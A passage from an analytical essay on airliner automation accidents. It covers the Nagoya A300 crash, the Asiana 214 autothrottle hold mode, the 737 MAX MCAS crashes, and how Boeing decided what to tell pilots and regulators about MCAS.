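| 58 | The captain takes the controls and pushes the wheel fully forward |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust, and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds, with the nose close to its highest angle of more than 52 degrees |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The trouble came from two sets of control surfaces working against each other. Pushing the control wheel lowers the nose by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. In go-around mode, the first officer could push the wheel to overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but he did not stop the autopilot from trimming, or adjusting the angle of the whole stabilizer. The autopilot kept trimming nose-up because the aircraft was not climbing as go-around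 mode required. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so changing the stabilizer's angle has a much greater effect than changing the elevators' angle by the same amount.

For a few seconds the two inputs roughly cancelled out and the aircraft flew level. It began to descend as the first officer reduced thrust, and the approach looked recoverable. The cockpit recorder three times picked up a sound that the commission took to be the first officer pressing the trim switch on his control wheel, probably to relieve the heavy force he was holding. The switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged. After he disconnected the autopilots, he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

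The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, since he mentioned it three times, but he seems not to have known how to get out of it. The pilots had to select both a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode. The commission thought it likely that they had pressed only the button for landing mode, which was not enough. Thirteen seconds after his last warning about go-around mode, the captain asked whether the aircraft was in landing mode.

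The captain also told the first officer to keep pushing. The commission offered three possible explanations. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had already left go-around mode, or he may have believed from his experience flying the Boeing 747 that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by pushing. The recordings were not enough to determine which explanation was correct, or even which pilot had engaged the autopilots.

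Airbus's manual contained a caution about this hazard. The commission concluded that the pilots had not properly understood it and that the manual's descriptions were hard for pilots to understand. It also thought that the aircraft did not alert pilots adequately when the stabilizer moved. The problem was therefore more than a failure to read the manual, because the caution had not given the pilots a usable understanding of what would happen if they pushed.

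The crew also made serious errors. The captain kept giving instructions without checking whether the first officer had managed to carry them out, and he took over late. Once the autopilots were off, the trim switch worked again, but he used it only in short bursts and was probably unaware of how far the stabilizer had moved. The crew also retracted the flaps further than the go-around procedure required. According to FlightGlobal's summary, the commission blamed Airbus for deficiencies in its flight control computers and China Airlines for pilot error and poor training. Blaming both companies seems fair, because the automation created the hazard, but the crew could probably have avoided it with an ordinary go-around at any time in the first half-minute.

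### The modification that China Airlines had not fitted

The design let the autopilot go on trimming against a pilot who was pushing the control column as hard as he could. Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, traced this to the European certification rules for the aircraft. Enough force on the column would disconnect the autopilot in other modes, but European regulators required that force alone should not do so in go-around mode. They had in mind a landing in fog so thick that the pilots cannot see the runway and the automation flies the whole approach. If the crew abandoned such a landing at the last moment, an accidental push on the controls could be disastrous, so pilots would have to disconnect the autopilot deliberately.

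The Japanese commission described the exception slightly more broadly, as covering both landing and go-around modes. Either way, it was a deliberate safety feature designed for a crew that wanted to go around, but the crew at Nagoya wanted to land.

By 1991, airlines had already reported three similar incidents in which an aircraft ended up badly out of trim. In a 1993 service bulletin, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if the pilot applied enough force to the control wheel. Airbus classified the modification as recommended. According to the Wikipedia article *China Airlines Flight 140*, the modification became available in September 1993, and China Airlines planned to install it on the aircraft that later crashed. The airline judged that it was not urgent, and the aircraft still had the old software seven months later.

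The modification would probably have made the difference. The first officer was already pushing when the autopilots came on, so they might have disconnected almost at once, with the stabilizer still near its normal setting. Learmount, too, thought that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected at that point. European regulators dropped their original requirement in March 1996 as a direct result of the accident. (The modification was on offer well before that, and Learmount does not explain how regulators reconciled the two.)

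Of the three accidents, this one bears most directly on updates, and the danger came from not installing one. The old software surprised the pilots with an exception that few pilots would have guessed, and the new version would have behaved as they seem to have expected. A developer who thinks that only changes to software cause surprises would miss this case.

The classification also mattered. Because the modification was only "recommended", each airline had to judge its urgency, and an airline that had not had one of the earlier incidents had little experience to base that judgement on. Optional modifications also mean that for months or years, aircraft with the same name and the same controls respond differently to the same push, so a pilot who learned on one could be surprised by another.

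### San Francisco, 2013: an autothrottle in hold

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco too low and too slow and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 had serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot flying was an experienced captain who had moved from the Airbus A320 and was still training on the 777. His instructor was the monitoring pilot.

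The autothrottle on a 777 normally controls the aircraft's speed, and the pilot believed it was doing so. He later told investigators he had expected it to add power before the speed fell too low. That belief was reasonable in most situations, because the system raises thrust when speed drops sharply, as the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) explained. On this approach, however, the autothrottle was in a mode that prevented it from adding power.

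The sequence began when the aircraft was too high and the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the autopilot panel. Pilots often use it to descend. But the crew had set 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, and the aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation, describes how the pilot countered the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. When he did this, the autothrottle switched to a mode called hold.

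In hold mode, the motors that move the thrust levers are disengaged, and thrust stays where the pilot has set it. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, said Boeing created the mode to give pilots more control. On older models, a pilot who wanted to adjust thrust briefly had to disconnect the autothrottle. With hold, the autothrottle stops moving the levers as soon as the pilot moves them. This is convenient for a pilot who intends to manage the thrust, but this pilot thought the autothrottle would do it. He left the levers at idle, and the aircraft kept slowing down.

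Nobody in the cockpit noticed the change. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an article in an aviation trade publication, the pilot did not announce that he had selected a new mode, as he should have, and the instructor was probably watching for the speed at which he could extend the flaps further. The article also describes a missed chance to recover. Asiana's procedure for a visual approach was to switch off both pilots' flight directors at the same time and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on, which would have reset the autothrottle and allowed it to control speed again. The crew never had both off at once. AIN reported that the NTSB found that this step was only an informal practice at the airline.

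Relying on a habit concerning the guidance bars on a display to restore speed control as a side effect is fragile. A crew that had picked up the habit without learning why both sets of bars were switched off together would have had no particular reason to take care over it.

An FAA test pilot had already raised a concern about a similar exception in the Boeing 787's autothrottle. During a certification flight, the pilot found that the speed fell and the autothrottle did not restore it. Boeing kept the logic and relied on the manual to explain it. Since the logic could surprise a test pilot, a trainee's misunderstanding of it is weaker evidence of a failing in the trainee.

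The NTSB nevertheless attributed the crash mainly to the pilots, who mismanaged the descent, failed to monitor their airspeed, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and delayed going around. It listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the autothrottle, autopilot and flight director, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB thought this made a mode error more likely. It also named poor communication between the pilots, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

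Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault for losing speed but wanted more of the blame to fall on the 777's design, and criticised its automation and warnings, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). The criticism has some merit, but crew error explains at least as much of this accident as the automation does. Hold mode explains why the thrust stayed at idle, but not why nobody responded in time to an airspeed indicator that both pilots could see. Watching airspeed on an approach is a basic skill that does not depend on knowing any particular mode.

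No recent change to the autothrottle explains this accident either. Airlines had been using it on the 777 for 18 years by the time of the NTSB's hearing. The pilot did not understand what state the system was in, and he may also have carried over a wrong expectation from another aircraft.

### Habits carried from one aircraft to another

Psychologists call it "negative transfer" when a habit learned on one system causes errors on another. The captain at Nagoya and the trainee at San Francisco are both plausible examples. Each had recently switched to an aircraft from a different manufacturer and expected it to behave in a way that would have been closer to correct for his previous aircraft.

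China Airlines' promotion system routinely moved pilots between aircraft types. First officers worked their way up to higher-ranked aircraft such as the 747, then normally went back to a lower-ranked type, such as the A300-600R, when they became captains. The Nagoya captain followed this path after leaving the Taiwanese air force in 1989. He flew as a first officer on two versions of the 747 and became a captain on the A300-600R in December 1992. He therefore had to adapt to a different manufacturer's automation at about the same time as he took command.

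His years on the 747 can explain only part of what happened. For most of the critical period the first officer was pushing the wheel, and he had never flown a 747. All his flying had been on the A300-600R, for about 1,030 hours, and on small aircraft during training, for about 590. He had been told to push, and pilots push the wheel forward to lower the nose in any aircraft with a control wheel.

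According to the Wikipedia article on the accident, the captain's belief about overriding the autopilot was correct for the configuration on which he had trained, as well as for the 747. If so, he may have learned how the modified system behaved before flying an aircraft that still had the old one, and the confusion at Nagoya would have been between two versions of the same aircraft. This remains uncertain because the commission mentions only the 747 in its list of explanations for his instructions.

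The Asiana pilot's years on the A320 might well have led him to expect a modern airliner to correct low speed automatically, since the A320 adds thrust when it is close to stalling. But he could have formed the same expectation on the 777, whose autothrottle restores speed in most other conditions. The exception also surprised the test pilot on the 787, and his surprise did not depend on experience with Airbus aircraft.

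At Nagoya, too, a pilot did not need 747 experience to think that pushing on the control column would defeat the autopilot, because on the A300-600R it did in most modes. In both accidents, the aircraft's usual behaviour supported the mistaken belief, and the exception applied only in a mode that the pilots had entered by accident or without understanding the result. Earlier experience probably strengthened the belief, but it is hard to show that experience created it.

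If the trouble comes from experience on a previous aircraft, a pilot most needs to learn how the two aircraft differ, so a course for former A320 pilots should cover points that a course for former 777 pilots could skip. If it comes from an exception within the aircraft itself, every pilot needs to learn that exception, however long they have flown the type. Better still, the manufacturer can remove the exception, as Airbus did with its modification.

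Nagoya also prompted the FAA to set up a two-year review of modern flight decks, which examined 24 accidents and serious incidents in which automation or its effect on pilots had played a significant part. Learmount counted 13 involving Airbus aircraft, six Boeing and three McDonnell Douglas. These figures cannot be used to compare the manufacturers' safety, because the reviewers chose events for what they revealed about automation and did not compare them with the number of flights.

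The factors that recurred in the review match much of what happened at Nagoya. Systems behaved inconsistently from one mode to another, crews knew too little about what the automation could do, confused pilots switched on an autopilot hoping to get back to the right path, and crews were reluctant to switch the automation off. Like Woods and Sarter, the reviewers found that pilots judged the automation more by the aircraft's movement than by the displays. At Nagoya that movement was misleading, because the aircraft descended roughly as the crew wanted for about 20 seconds while the stabilizer was at or near its nose-up limit.

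## How MCAS changed the behaviour of the 737

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to be familiar to pilots of its predecessor, the 737 NG. As part of that effort, MCAS made the MAX feel like the NG in a kind of manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely fly. But when a sensor failed, several pilot habits that had worked on earlier 737s no longer worked because of MCAS.

The MAX crashes combined two causes of surprise. The first was that the pilots had moved to a new version of a familiar type, although nobody had altered the aircraft they already knew. The second was a sensor failure that then put the new version into a state they had never seen.

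### Why larger engines led to new software

The 737 sits close to the ground and the MAX's engines are wider than the NG's, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. As the MAX nears a stall, its engine casings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose further. The pilot can then pull the nose up with less force than before, although certification rules require the force to increase as a stall approaches.

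MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the control column. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, describe it as a way to imitate the control feel and pitching behaviour of the 737 NG. Boeing built MCAS into the Speed Trim System, which moves the stabilizer during manual flight to help hold the speed the pilot has set.

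### How MCAS worked

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) explained MCAS's logic in its 2019 report on the first crash. MCAS could activate only with the autopilot off, the flaps fully retracted, and the angle of attack above a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle and speed. Once the angle fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

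Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches under their thumbs on the control wheel. This also reset the system, and if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, it activated again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If a pilot stopped short, the next activation started with the nose already trimmed too far down.

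With a working sensor, MCAS would lower the nose, the angle of attack would fall, and the system would then undo its own movement. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the reading stayed high however far the nose dropped, so MCAS could keep activating until the pilots extended the flaps, engaged the autopilot or cut power to the trim motor.

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using the sensor on its own side. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. A faulty left sensor might therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next. Boeing's repaired software compares both sensors.

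### The 2016 redesign

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to about 0.6 degrees per activation. It was meant for flight at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound) and activated only when the angle of attack and g-load were both high, as in a steep, tightening turn.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. Boeing raised the limit on stabilizer movement to about 2.5 degrees at low speeds, extended the speed range down to about Mach 0.2, and dropped the g-load condition. The angle-of-attack reading alone could now trigger MCAS in the minutes after takeoff.

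The cockpit shows the stabilizer's position on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, where one unit is one degree. On the Ethiopian flight, the stabilizer was at 4.6 units when MCAS first activated. Two activations of 2.5 degrees each would have driven it to the nose-down limit, whereas the original version of MCAS would have needed eight.

### What 737 pilots could no longer rely on

The most important change concerned the effect of pulling back on the control column, which is a pilot's natural reaction when the nose drops. On earlier 737s, pulling back could stop a runaway stabilizer (one that keeps moving when it should not), because switches connected to the columns interrupted the trim motor when a pilot moved the column against the direction of the trim. If a faulty autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-down, a pilot who pulled back stopped the trim without having to work out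 what had gone wrong.

The 737 had a protection that stopped nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back on the control column. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. Barshi and colleagues point out that pulling back on a MAX therefore stopped nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS. A pilot could not tell which program was moving the stabilizer, so the result of pulling would seem unpredictable. The researchers classify this as a mode error and suggest that a clear indication of the active mode, an alert or better education could have prevented this confusion.

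Boeing also changed the cutout switches on the centre console. On the NG, one switch disconnected the autopilot's trim and the other disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot could in principle stop the automation and keep using the thumb switches. On the MAX, moving either switch removes power from the trim motor. The pilots must then turn a wheel beside their seats, which moves the stabilizer through cables. The difference is smaller than it may seem, because the NG's runaway stabilizer checklist already required pilots to use both switches.

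Several other expectations also failed:

- A runaway stabilizer was supposed to move continuously. MCAS moved it in bursts, with pauses after the pilot trimmed. Pilots were also used to the trim wheel turning by itself after takeoff, because the Speed Trim System often operates then.
- Retracting the flaps is a routine step after takeoff. On a MAX with a faulty sensor, it enabled MCAS.
- On the NG, a bad angle-of-attack reading could trigger a false stall warning and upset the airspeed display, but there was no MCAS to respond by pushing the nose down.
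- The NG warned pilots with an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two sensors differed. Boeing intended the MAX to do the same, but a software error limited the message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen.

Boeing discovered the missing message in 2017 and planned to restore it in 2020. It considered the message supplementary because the checklist for it did not require the pilots to do anything. But the KNKT concluded that only the tasks mechanics perform in response to the message would have fixed the fault on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed. The message did not appear on that aircraft because Lion Air had not bought the optional display.

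### Lion Air, 28 and 29 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old and had been showing speed and altitude faults on the captain's side for several days. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement read 21 degrees too high. A test during installation should have revealed this, but the engineer did not record the results. The engineer gave investigators a photograph of the captain's display, supposedly taken after the repair, but the clock on the display showed a time before the new sensor had arrived.

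On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff. The aircraft then began trimming itself nose-down. Aviation Safety Network counted three such movements before the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, as a third pilot in the cockpit had suggested. According to the Polish magazine Altair, the captain later switched the electric trim back on, but the problem returned almost immediately. He switched the electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

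According to FlightGlobal, the KNKT thought that knowing about the sensor repair may have helped the crew. The KNKT also called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running "highly unusual", but none of the three checklists he used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cutout switches, which the next crew most needed to know about.

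The aircraft took off the following morning as Lion Air flight 610 with the same fault. This time there was no third pilot in the cockpit, and the crew's manual did not explain MCAS. When the flaps finished retracting about two minutes after takeoff, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain asked the first officer to extend the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though neither pilot could have known why it had that effect.

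The flaps stayed at least partly extended for more than two and a half minutes. Then somebody retracted them, with no discussion on the cockpit recorder, and MCAS activated as soon as they were fully up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended.

MCAS activated 21 times over about the next five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. In one activation, it moved the stabilizer from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds of trim to bring it back to 6.27. With the flaps up, the trim switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so the pilots had to trim for longer than MCAS had run to reverse its effect.

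The captain never mentioned what he was doing. Barshi and colleagues suggest that, with the column shaking in his hands, he may not have been fully aware of it himself. The first officer was busy with the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him over a minute to find, while air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The aircraft was properly trimmed at the handover, and the first officer had little sign of how much work that had required. Six seconds later, MCAS activated and ran for eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for one second in response. In the final minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten. He pulled on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds. He said that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who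 was talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, asking why one crew had coped with the failure and the next had not. The first crew knew about the repair and had an extra pilot free to watch and think. On flight 610, the captain's trimming kept the aircraft under control but hid the problem from the first officer, who would have to take over.

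### Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019

The Ethiopian crew had more reason to recognise MCAS, because the first crash had made it public and their airline had distributed information about it. The captain had 8,122 flight hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer had only 361 hours in total.

Just after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and continued for almost the whole flight. He tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for about half a minute, during which the crew began retracting the flaps. The table is based on the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

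| Seconds after MCAS first activated | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units while the captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force |
| 14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 22–29 | MCAS activates again, and the captain stops it early with nine seconds of nose-up trim |
| 38 | The pilots use the cutout switches, as the first officer has suggested, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units |
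| 43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabilizer does not move |
| 81 | The overspeed warning sounds as the aircraft passes 340 knots |
| 107–116 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
| 184–191 | The captain says "Put them up", and the pilots restore power to the trim motor and make two brief nose-up inputs |
| 201–206 | MCAS activates a fourth time and moves the stabilizer to 1 unit |
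| 224 | The recordings end, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon |

All 157 people on board died. The crew had identified the correct switches within 40 seconds, and the switches did cut power to the stabilizer. But this also left the stabilizer stuck at 2.3 units, about half its setting before MCAS first activated. The pilots had to hold the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

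The Ethiopian crew's only remaining way to move the stabilizer was to turn the trim wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as an aircraft flies faster, because the air presses harder on the tail, and pulling on the column adds to the load on the stabilizer. The Lion Air crew on 28 October had managed to trim by hand, but the Ethiopian aircraft was badly out of trim and flying at around 340 knots.

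Restoring the electric trim was understandable, but it also let MCAS move the stabilizer again. The pilots could have used the thumb switches to trim the aircraft fully and then switched the electric trim off again. At the rate recorded on the Lion Air flight, returning to 4.6 units would have taken about 12 seconds of continuous trim. Their two inputs were much shorter, and MCAS activated about five seconds after the second one.

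### The assumed four-second response

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result "catastrophic".

In certification, a catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing. It must be extremely improbable, with a chance of no more than about one in a billion. Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS activation the lower rating of "major", which covers a significant loss of safety margin or increase in the crew's workload. Creedy (2019) explained in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing's assumptions about pilots helped make it acceptable for MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

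According to the flight recorders, the pilots on both flights took longer than the assumed four seconds to counter MCAS with nose-up trim. The Lion Air captain first used it about 11 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the Ethiopian captain after 14 seconds. The Lion Air first officer took eight seconds after he had taken over. The pilots may have reacted sooner than these figures suggest, because a pilot can pull on the column before using the trim, and the Ethiopian captain was already pulling hard. But pulling could not stop MCAS, so the delay in trimming mattered. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in its full nine seconds, compared with about 1.1 degrees if it had been stopped after four.

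The Lion Air captain became much quicker with repetition, and began trimming within four seconds in 14 of the 21 later activations. Four seconds may therefore be a fair estimate for a pilot who expects the nose to drop and already knows how to respond, but it was a poor one for a pilot meeting MCAS for the first time with a stall warning shaking the column. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the KNKT told victims' families the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but proved incorrect. The problem therefore lay in the guidance as well as in Boeing's analysis.

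### The dispute over crews and maintenance

The KNKT attributed the Lion Air crash to several factors, including the design and certification of MCAS, an undetected sensor fault and an incomplete log entry from the previous flight. A summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, which instructors had already noticed in training. The first officer's training record mentions poor situational awareness and difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand.

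These findings help explain why the crew lost control, but they don't make the design assumption more reasonable. Both pilots had passed their checks and were qualified to fly the aircraft. A safety analysis has to hold for the range of pilots airlines employ, including those having a bad day.

Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS alone. In their probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they described repeated nose-down inputs and called the activation "unrecoverable". Their chief investigator, Amdeye Ayalew, also blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough (Africanews, 2022).

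The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but disputed the word "unrecoverable". It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time, and it wanted the Ethiopian report to say so. John Lauber, a former NTSB board member, said investigators should have explored why the crew failed to take effective action, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

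France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, which had helped to read the damaged flight recorders, set out its objections in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The BEA accepted the Ethiopian findings about MCAS, and its main criticism concerned the minute or so before MCAS first activated. A stall warning required the crew to switch off the autopilot and autothrottle, but the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot and left the autothrottle on. Messages showing that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed required another checklist. Neither pilot mentioned these messages, and the BEA thought they had probably not seen them.

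If the crew had followed the airspeed checklist, they would also have set a specific thrust. Instead, the engines stayed at takeoff power, and the increasing speed made the column and the trim wheel harder to move. Thrust is the BEA's strongest point, because lower thrust could have given the crew more time and perhaps kept the trim wheel usable.

The automation also contributed to this error. The autothrottle would normally have reduced thrust for the climb, but the bad sensor data caused the flight management computer to stop sending it valid commands. The crew received no alert, and the flight mode annunciator kept showing "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", the mode for climb thrust. Pilots should notice excessive speed, but pilots in earlier studies had often missed small, unannounced differences like the one on this display.

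The BEA also criticised the captain for trimming too little after the first activation. Crews who tried the scenario in a simulator said they would instinctively have trimmed as much as they needed. This is useful evidence that the aircraft was controllable, but crews in an investigation know that a failure is coming, so they are a poor guide to what a surprised pilot will do.

Investigators also disagreed about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The BEA and NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical and flight control faults that had begun 18 days after delivery, which a bird strike could not explain. The sensor manufacturer's tests of how the vane could break favour an impact. Either way, MCAS could not recognise that a reading of 74.5 degrees was false.

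Investigators have good reason to include crew performance, since they can learn from how the pilots missed opportunities to save the aircraft. But many of those opportunities required the pilots to diagnose, within a minute or two, a false stall warning, conflicting airspeed readings and an uncommanded dive, all caused by the same sensor.

The BEA also criticised how Ethiopian Airlines told pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. The airline relied on an electronic document system called Logipad, which could not show whether pilots had read and understood the information.

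## Why pilots were not told about MCAS

Boeing decided how to describe MCAS several years before the 737 MAX carried passengers, and the cost of pilot training influenced many of its choices. The fullest account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The staff criticized Boeing harshly but quoted its internal emails and its replies at length.

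### The Level B goal

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to fly the MAX after no more than Level B differences training, which they could complete on a computer. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off the schedule, and some airlines had too few simulators to provide it.

In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Southwest ordered 150 of the aircraft that month, so Boeing stood to lose $150 million. It also promised to cover Southwest's direct training expenses beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator.

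Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was "a design objective". In May 2013 he sent senior engineers a list of 14 unresolved issues, including keeping differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B. His concerns included an autopilot change that MCAS made necessary. The Level B goal also affected other parts of the aircraft. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a backup for the ordinary airspeed sensors, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

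Boeing promised Level B to customers before the FAA had decided. In March 2014, it showed Ethiopian Airlines slides saying that training would be "limited to Level B", with a small note that this depended on certification. That July, it announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need simulator training. As late as May 2015, FAA staff believed that several of the MAX's systems, though not MCAS, would require simulator training. The FAA provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016 and estimated that pilots would need about two hours to finish the course it approved.

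The goal itself was legitimate. Pilots need less training for an aircraft that behaves like its predecessor, and their existing habits are more likely to work on it. But Boeing committed to the goal before it knew how the final version of MCAS would behave, which gave employees a reason to treat any new function as minor.

### The 2013 meeting

On 21 May 2013, Boeing employees recorded a problem in a company compliance-tracking database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". A new name meant changes to manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the system under "revised speed trim". 737 pilots were already familiar with the Speed Trim System.

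By 7 June the group had decided instead that employees would keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. According to an email summarising the meeting, if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group also agreed to make a presentation for European regulators consistent with this description.

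The group asked one of Boeing's authorized representatives whether the plan was acceptable, and the representative agreed to it. Authorized representatives are Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA and are supposed to put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the meeting had ended with a decision to keep the name, which is true but omits the other half of the decision. The committee acknowledged that no senior officials attended and that Boeing sometimes did describe MCAS to the FAA as new. The plan was therefore to make the system sound less significant, not to conceal its existence, and the employees wrote down their commercial reason.

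The description was also technically accurate, because Boeing had built MCAS into the Speed Trim System, but it would have given pilots a poor mental model. MCAS moves the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim does, and Indonesian investigators thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim's, which pilots have no reason to resist.

Boeing had also considered a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate, according to a design memo from November 2012. Boeing dropped it, and its chief engineer for commercial aircraft, John Hamilton, later explained that the existing "speed trim fail" light covered the same function. The new light would not have warned either crew, because in both cases MCAS activated when it should not have. But it would have shown pilots that the system existed, and they would probably have wanted to know what it did.

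### What Southwest learned in 2014

In July 2014, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot at Boeing, and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on MAX training. Two slides covered MCAS. They explained that it moved the stabilizer nose-down by itself when the angle of attack passed a threshold, that it operated near a stall, and that it did not work with the autopilot engaged. They also stated that it made the MAX handle like the 737-800, a version of the NG, and that pilots would see slight trim wheel movement.

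This was a reasonable summary of MCAS at the time. A pilot who had seen it would have known that software could trim the nose down in manual flight. But it described the system working properly and did not cover what a failed sensor might do. Boeing also redesigned MCAS less than two years later, which made the slides out of date.

Southwest did not pass the information on to its MAX pilots, according to the committee, and Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from the documents it gave to airlines. The episode supports Boeing's claim that it told some customers about MCAS, but telling an airline did not ensure that its pilots would find out, because nobody required the airline to tell them.

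### The request to delete MCAS from the manual

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. About three hours later, at 11:16, Forkner, by then the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He emailed the request to an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which evaluates what training pilots need.

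Forkner described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning pilots would not notice it, and wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official did not know about the redesign and agreed to the request.

Forkner's description was fair for the original design. But after the redesign, a failed sensor could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb, and pilots would notice its effects.

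The committee found no evidence of whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote that morning, so the timing looks suspicious but does not prove he deceived the FAA. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, both thought someone should have told him but could not say whether anyone had. Leverkuhn had not known Forkner was making the request.

Forkner learned more that November. After a simulator session, he messaged a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer later argued that Forkner was describing a simulator that was not working properly. "Unknowingly" supports Forkner's defense of his actions in March, but it is harder to reconcile with his request in January 2017 that the FAA also remove MCAS from the tables listing differences between the NG and the MAX.

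Even senior staff had only partial knowledge of MCAS. Teal approved the redesign without knowing that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly to it in a simulator. Boeing recorded the simulator result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 and could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The people deciding whether pilots needed to know about MCAS therefore had incomplete information about it.

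### The alert that did not work

Boeing left MCAS out of the manual. It also failed to tell pilots that the "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which warns of conflicting angle-of-attack readings, did not work on over 80% of the MAX fleet, even though the manual described it.

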